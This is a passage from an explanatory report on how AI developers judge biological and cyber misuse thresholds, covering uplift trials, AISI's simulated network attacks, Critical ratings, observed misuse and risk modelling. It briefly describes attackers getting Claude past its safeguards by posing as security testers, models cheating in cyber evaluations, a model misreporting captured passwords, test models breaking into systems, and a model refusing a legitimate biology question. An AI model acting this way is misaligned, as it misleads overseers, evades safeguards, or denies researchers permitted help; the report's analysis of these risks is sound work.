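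It is also unclear why the limit should be a doubling. Doubling the 6.6% rate would mean that about 13 novices in 100 finished instead of about seven, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. The right limit depends partly on how much laboratory success raises the likelihood of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

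A supporter of the likelihood standard could use the whole estimate instead of only checking whether it crosses a threshold. The published figures fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale fairly well, which would put the chance that models at least double a novice's success on a typical task at about 13%. The developer could include that chance when calculating expected harm. For a harm as large as an epidemic, 13% is not negligible, but it is the chance that models give novices this much help, and the chance of an attack would be much lower.

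### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and have trouble writing down. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

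But some of the trouble came from bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the DNA task using the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group with models. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

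Nobody knows whether the others would have succeeded with correct advice, and the 29 may have been more careful or able than the rest. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that hands-on skill was the only barrier. This matters because developers can correct bad advice by training better models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did.

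That is a reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, but it doesn't measure uplift. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory with AI concerns models more than a year old.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decided

Anthropic and OpenAI made their first major biological decisions before Hong and colleagues had any results. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the decision was based partly on uplift in trials where novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, although earlier trials of this kind had samples as small as eight to ten people. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift for Opus 4 as 2.53-fold.

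Anthropic announced that it could not clearly rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, though it had been able to for earlier models. In response, it added filters that look for requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. It still released the model to the public.

OpenAI made a similar judgment in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in the biological and chemical area as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the High threshold of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating activated safeguards including training to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring of conversations, and action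 against accounts that misuse the system, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Hong and colleagues' trial is a partial check on Anthropic's decision to add filters, because participants could use Opus 4 without its safety classifiers. Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, when planning results suggested a substantial uplift and there were no laboratory results. A developer that insisted on demonstrated uplift in a laboratory would have waited nine months for the trial's results and then added no filters. A supporter of the marginal-uplift standard could argue that this would have been correct, because the trial did not confirm the danger. But the trial didn't exclude a substantial uplift either. Given how much harm a biological attack could do, Anthropic's decision seems reasonable, particularly since the safeguards allowed it to release the model.

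Doubt is harder to act on at the next threshold. Zhang recounts in the taxonomy of threat actors that in February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The model was already available to the public. Anthropic could respond to similar doubt at the lower threshold with filters, but that response would achieve less against state programs, which have their own experts and are more likely to get around filters.

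Anthropic has judged its later models against the new CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with basic training, and CB-2, which concerns more capable groups. For Claude Mythos Preview, the evidence included a planning trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with access to the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But none of the plans was fully viable. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

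Whether that judgment was right depends on what "significantly help" means. If it means a measurable improvement for capable people, the trial is strong evidence that the model had gone at least part of the way to CB-2. If the help has to produce a workable plan, the flaws in the best plans are strong evidence that it had not. Anthropic could make such judgments easier to check by specifying how good a plan has to be and how many participants have to produce one. The trial is of limited use for CB-1, because people with doctorates can spot mistakes that someone with basic training would miss.

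Filters remain the usual response at the lower level, but they can block legitimate research. In September 2026, the biologist behind *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) and a colleague asked six models how a laboratory technique helps detect infections in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, with a message that its safeguards were stronger because the model was more capable. The other five answered. The best answers came from two open-weight models, and the colleague, an expert in the subject, scored them 85%. A single question doesn't show how often this happens, but this refusal inconvenienced a legitimate researcher and would have done little to stop anyone who could use an open model.

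### Knowledge and the ability to make a weapon

Skeptics object that most of this evidence concerns what people or models know. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent "is not as simple as" putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models help with research and planning but argues that most of the difficult steps are physical. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of seven required steps has a less than 1% chance of completing them all, and help with a few steps leaves the overall chance very low.

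Olvera's arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how many steps the model improves. If the model made one of the seven steps certain, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it multiplied the chance at every step by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task, the overall chance would rise to about 9%. There was no sign in the trial that gains built up this way. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly lower than the 1.42 for a single typical task, but both estimates are very uncertain. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a novice's chances may be much worse than 50%.

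Question sets can show that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, and developers used them for this purpose while models still scored below experts. Once models score above experts, the tests no longer offer that reassurance, and a developer has to run other tests or act without it.

Novices may also be the wrong test subjects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' accuracy also rose more than the students', although neither rise was statistically significant. Nobody appears to have measured AI uplift for trained biologists in a laboratory. If people with biology training are the first to become dangerous with a model's help, a trial with novices will detect the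 problem late.

### Have developers waited too long?

Other critics think developers demand too much evidence or respond too weakly. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report on experts who test chatbots for AI companies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and added steps he hadn't asked about. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers draw on public information and do not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

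The "public information" part of that reply is weak, because Zhang and colleagues' participants did much better with models than with the internet alone. The claim about real-world harm is easier to defend, because no attack has happened and the laboratory trial did not demonstrate that models helped novices complete the core tasks. But the companies can't establish that claim with the current evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help from their models. Relman's test also has limits, since an expert can recognize a dangerous answer that a novice might not know how to use.

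One of the researchers who ran the laboratory trial drew lessons from it in a post for METR (2026). The trial lowered several people's estimates of the current risk, and the researcher considers that useful. But trials may understate what people could do after more practice with a model, or with tools others build on it. The researcher therefore argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Filters take months to develop, and using them early lets a developer find and reduce mistaken refusals.

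Trials are also too slow for release schedules. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The post proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. A developer could then release a model and strengthen its safeguards if the next trial gave a worrying result. This approach assumes that misuse is unlikely enough to make a few months of higher risk tolerable, and that the developer has not released the weights.

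Even regular trials might not give developers an agreed numerical threshold for action. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm. They produced illustrative estimates for cyberattacks but judged the evidence on biology too thin to support any numerical threshold.

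## What have cyber evaluations been taken to show?

People attack computer networks every day and some of those attacks become known, so a developer can compare its forecast of cyber misuse with what happens later. Nobody can do that yet for AI-assisted biological attacks. Cyber tests also come closer to the harm itself, because a language model can run commands on a network but can't grow a virus. A user who hands over the whole job may need little skill, so the gap between what a model can do alone and what a novice can do with it is probably smaller than in biology. The novice still has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards and find a target that won't detect the attack.

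### From single exercises to simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as exploiting websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

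AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, down from the institute's November 2025 estimate of eight months. The test is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

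An exercise that tests one skill doesn't show whether a model can combine dozens of actions across many machines, as a real intruder has to. To test this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that includes scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes.

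| Simulation | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first published figure | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, figure from May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial systems | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
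| Zero Energy, a better-secured network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 differ by one run, and AISI did not explain the change in its May post. A model with a true success rate of 25% would complete exactly two runs in ten about 28% of the time and exactly three about 25% of the time. The figures are therefore compatible, and neither precisely measures how often GPT-5.5 succeeds.

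The two Mythos Preview figures differ because AISI tested a newer version the second time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* adds that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that Anthropic's partners received the newer, much stronger one. People who judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to be about equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version, which Anthropic never gave to those partners.

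Small gains in reliability can produce large changes in the number of completed runs. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to complete 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to complete 60%. The average number of steps completed, a steadier measure, was 22 for the early version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the simulations differ from a defended network

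The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no defenders and little defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, emphasizes that the institute had planted no route into the network. The network also has stronger controls, such as a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks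 on each machine. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Zero Energy still isn't a fully defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards.
- No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
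- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems more easily than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords.

The test may also understate what AI can do, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test is therefore fairly strong evidence of danger to organizations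 that don't monitor their networks, but much weaker evidence about those with a good security team.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so someone who requires measured uplift could call the evidence incomplete. Skilled people broke into networks long before language models existed, and much of the uplift in cyber probably comes from lower cost and greater scale. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a criminal group with $10,000 could pay for about 59 runs, if it could get the model without its safeguards. A trial that measured only whether people broke in more often with the model would miss this advantage for a group that already knew how to break in.

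Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its result before counting it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI began acting on the possibility that its models had reached a cyber threshold before any clearly had. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from that July, treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High too.

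Based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. The announcement was already a safety finding, because OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

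To reach Critical, a model must be able to exploit, on its own, zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or to carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. High scores on older tests could not establish either ability. For example, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model may have seen some of them in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a 2024 flaw it recalled.

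The evidence that OpenAI gathered next addressed the wording of the threshold more directly:

- **Newer flaws.** OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days along the way.
- **A browser.** OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Opening a web page was then enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer.
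- **An operating system.** Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results are good evidence that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in hardened software without human guidance. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" critical systems and for flaws of "all severity levels", because OpenAI described only two expert-led targets in detail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in widely used products. But it solved none of the hardest challenges and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Its evasion score was 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, which is some reason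 to doubt that it would do as well against an alert security team.

OpenAI's testers gave GPT-6 Astra source code, up to 64 subordinate agents and many hours, so differences in targets and effort may explain part of the disagreement. On a strict reading, OpenAI may still not have shown the "many" in its own definition of Critical. But calling the model Critical was the cautious choice, and Zero Energy later supported it. AISI gave Astra a goal without telling it how to reach it, and the model found a way through a hardened network every time it was able to finish.

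### Where the likelihood of misuse comes in

Neither condition for the Critical level mentions an attacker, how many people would try an attack, or what damage they would do. A model could meet the threshold while kept in a laboratory where nobody could misuse it. Such a threshold makes sense for deciding how to protect a model during development, because someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm without a malicious user. But a Critical rating alone is not enough to decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

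OpenAI considered the likelihood of misuse when it chose safeguards and access. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and the refusal rate on its tests of cyber jailbreaks rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. It also set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk and used classifiers to block abuse that the model did not refuse. On September 3, two days after confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI broadly released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

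On November 5, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical but gave it only to selected customers it had vetted. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the restriction to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws, and says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

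Two models with the same Critical rating had very different release conditions. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so the rating can't show how far above the threshold each model is. It also can't show how many attackers could get the dangerous help. OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards make misuse unlikely enough, and this argument determined who could use each model.

### Anthropic's policy without a cyber threshold

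Anthropic has no comparable rating. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic described dangerous cyber abilities in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy but said that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0. Anthropic still tests for cyber capability, and in June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. But under version 3.0, no cyber result automatically requires particular safeguards.

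Anthropic had no published threshold, but it withheld Mythos Preview from the public over cyber concerns. OpenAI had one and released GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described the two models as similarly capable, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly worse. If so, the company without a threshold was the more cautious one. The comparison is less striking because Anthropic's partners had a stronger version than the one AISI first tested, but it still shows that a published threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for restricting access.

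A company without a threshold can consider everything it knows about a model, its likely users and the state of defenses. But outsiders can't tell in advance what result would make the company act, or accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't. Next year, Anthropic could release a model as capable as Mythos Preview without violating any cyber threshold.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. For example, a model might be able to automate attacks on well-defended targets, while its developer expects strong safeguards or a small number of attackers to keep the added harm small. The two companies could then disagree about whether there was a safety finding even if they agreed on every test result.

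### Misuse that people have observed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a large espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted roughly 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers got past Claude's training partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers could not rely on everything it told them.

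The campaign is strong evidence on parts of the path from capability to harm that tests usually leave out. The group wanted to misuse the model, got past its safeguards and succeeded against some real targets. Under the observed-misuse standard, the campaign was a safety finding three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. But it doesn't establish how much Claude added, because a state-sponsored group has its own experts and Anthropic could not observe what they would have achieved without the model. Claude may have saved them weeks of work or let them attack more organizations at once, which are different kinds of uplift.

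Other threat reports describe smaller advantages. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that the attackers it had banned were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. The following month, Google reported that Russian government hackers in Ukraine had used malware that prompted an openly available model to write its commands. Both reports predate the Critical ratings, so they can't show what attackers would do with a model like Astra.

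The newer evidence is less detailed. CNA reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it said it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by malicious cyber actors. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. "Suspected" and "reportedly" are important qualifications, and Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services. Engadget attributes days of disruption at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to an "AI-powered hack", but that label doesn't establish whether AI found the way in or just wrote a convincing email.

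Reported misuse may rise only because developers detect more of it. If attackers misuse a service 1,000 times a year and the developer detects 10% of the cases, it can report 100. If it improves its monitoring and detects 20%, it can report 200, even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed. Reports could also fall because attackers have moved to open-weight models, which no developer monitors. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may have reasons to emphasize either the danger or their success in stopping it.

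The 2026 break-ins by models under test, including the one at Hugging Face, involved no malicious user, so they are weak evidence about how likely misuse is.

Even complete records would not easily show whether OpenAI's thresholds are in the right place. If attacks did not increase in the year after a Critical model's release, the capability might have been less dangerous than OpenAI thought, or the safeguards might have worked. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many attackers the safeguards stopped and what those people did next. Attacks with open-weight models of similar ability would be useful evidence, because attackers can remove those models' refusals.

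Observed misuse is therefore more useful for correcting a judgment than for making the first one. If a report shows that attackers regularly get past a safeguard, the developer should strengthen it, even if tests predicted it would work. But waiting for such a report before adding any safeguards would leave the first victims unprotected, and they might not learn of the attack for months.

### What restrictions cost defenders

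Security teams need many of the same abilities as attackers, because proving that a flaw is dangerous often requires exploiting it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that did not seem related to cybersecurity.

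OpenAI's main remedy is a program called Daybreak, which has two levels of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the first, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders for tasks such as finding flaws and checking that patches work. When OpenAI introduced the two levels in August, Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters. The model could still refuse some of the riskiest requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The second level, Daybreak Red, gives access to specialized models for more advanced work.

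Restricted models can still do a lot of good. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla considered highly severe. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches. Everyone who installs the patches benefits, including people who can't get access to the model.

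But OpenAI and its customers are unlikely to search every hospital's network or every small company's software. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a serious objection, because restrictions may most inconvenience the people who follow the rules.

The threshold for acting should count these losses among the harms of safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking all advanced cyber requests would prevent 20 break-ins a year but cause defenders to miss flaws that lead to 30 others. The block would do more harm than good. If vetted access restored 80% of the defenders' work, the missed flaws would lead to only six break-ins, and the restriction would prevent 14 on balance. If half the blocked attackers then switched to an open-weight model,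 it would prevent only four on balance, and if 80% switched, it would again do more harm than good.

Nobody has published good estimates of these quantities, but there is some evidence on how soon attackers will have an alternative. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap held for Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is uncertain because AISI measured the gap on less capable models, and the gap could be wider for the most difficult attacks.

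If the estimate is roughly right, restricting Astra's cyber abilities gives defenders only a few more months. The benefit depends on how many flaws they can find and fix in that time. The NCSC now advises organizations to address vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. If the restriction slows this work, defenders lose some of the time they gained. This is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, and to measure how often safeguards block legitimate work as carefully as how often they stop attacks.

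## Can the likelihood of misuse be estimated?

Nobody knows how many attacks the restrictions on Astra prevent, so we can't be confident that they justify the burden on defenders. The same number is missing for any rule that depends on likelihood, such as Google DeepMind's, which refers to "additional expected harm". Researchers have tried to estimate it by combining incident records, test scores and expert judgment. They have produced very uncertain dollar figures for cyberattacks, but only forecasts for biological weapons, with very little data to check them against.

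### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of criminals using it to cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries have such rules. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. But regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, their limits on annual probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

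In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They thought this could make the thresholds too strict, since attackers may not get access to the model and defenses may improve.

They nevertheless advise against letting risk estimates decide anything on their own. A company should choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push its risk past that threshold, and base most of its decisions on tests of those capabilities, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company could still have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

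A risk threshold fixed in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an attack into stages and asking a different assessor about each. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to adjust an answer to reach a desired total.

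### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, describes how to produce such an estimate. The method starts with scenarios that specify who attacks, whom they attack and how. Its categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the researchers drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and choose a small set to represent the rest.

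For each scenario, they estimate four quantities:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The probability of success is itself a product. If an attack has k necessary steps, then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing that step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Some steps offer alternatives. If an attacker can get into a network by phishing, with a 20% chance, or through a software flaw, with a 10% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%.

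The researchers make the estimate twice, first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers who have the model. The difference is the harm the model adds. The following figures are invented, for a ransomware scenario in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
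| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of taking over other machines | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of getting paid | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $90 million | About $207 million |

The model adds about $117 million in harm. Raising only the success rate would add $54 million, and raising only the number of attempts would add about $40 million. The other $24 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. A trial that measured only how often attackers succeed would therefore miss more than half the added harm.

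Estimates for attacks without AI can draw on incident records and past cases. There is little comparable data on attacks with AI, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to relate each quantity in the estimate to performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and fill in the values between the answers. They can then use a new model's benchmark score to produce a new risk estimate without questioning the experts again.

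For each quantity, experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible harms instead of a single number, so it can support a claim such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

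### What the cyber experts estimated

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of these, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates independently, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

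A full set of expert estimates for one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To cover all nine, the researchers used language models instructed to answer as various kinds of security expert. The models gave probabilities close to the human ones but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, and so a lower total risk. Their estimates also expressed less uncertainty than the humans' did, which is a reason for caution, since nothing suggests that the models had better information.

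In seven of the nine scenarios, the models available at the time increased the risk. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and all four quantities contributed to the added harm. The researchers present the results as tentative and recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The methodology paper reports one small check of expert review. The researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with their stated reasons, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that an expert will notice a badly wrong number. It doesn't show that the other nine were right, because he may share the researchers' misconceptions.

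### A common threshold for cyber misuse

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the same approach to look for a minimum threshold that could apply to every developer. Their basic equation for an attack pathway j is

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability of success, and h is the harm per success. To get the harm that AI adds, they calculate this with and without the model, take the difference, and add up the differences for all the pathways:

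ΔE[H] = Σ (E[Hⱼ] with AI − E[Hⱼ] without AI).

They then multiply by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the model is released. The scalar is 1 for a model anyone can use through a public service, 2 for open weights, and less than 1 when the developer restricts access.

Their starting point is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with global spending on cybersecurity. For comparison, the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, which is a lower bound because many victims don't report their losses.

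Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, totaling $100 billion. They then suppose that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. This adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The ten pathways together add $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available.

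| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

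To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows. The figure is about 7.4% at the low end of the baseline and about 0.7% at the high end.

Anterola and colleagues took the $500 billion total from other researchers and the 60% from AISI, but chose nearly all the other numbers themselves. They decided how to divide the total among the pathways, and chose the increases in attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure scalars. They acknowledge this and describe the dollar figures as illustrations.

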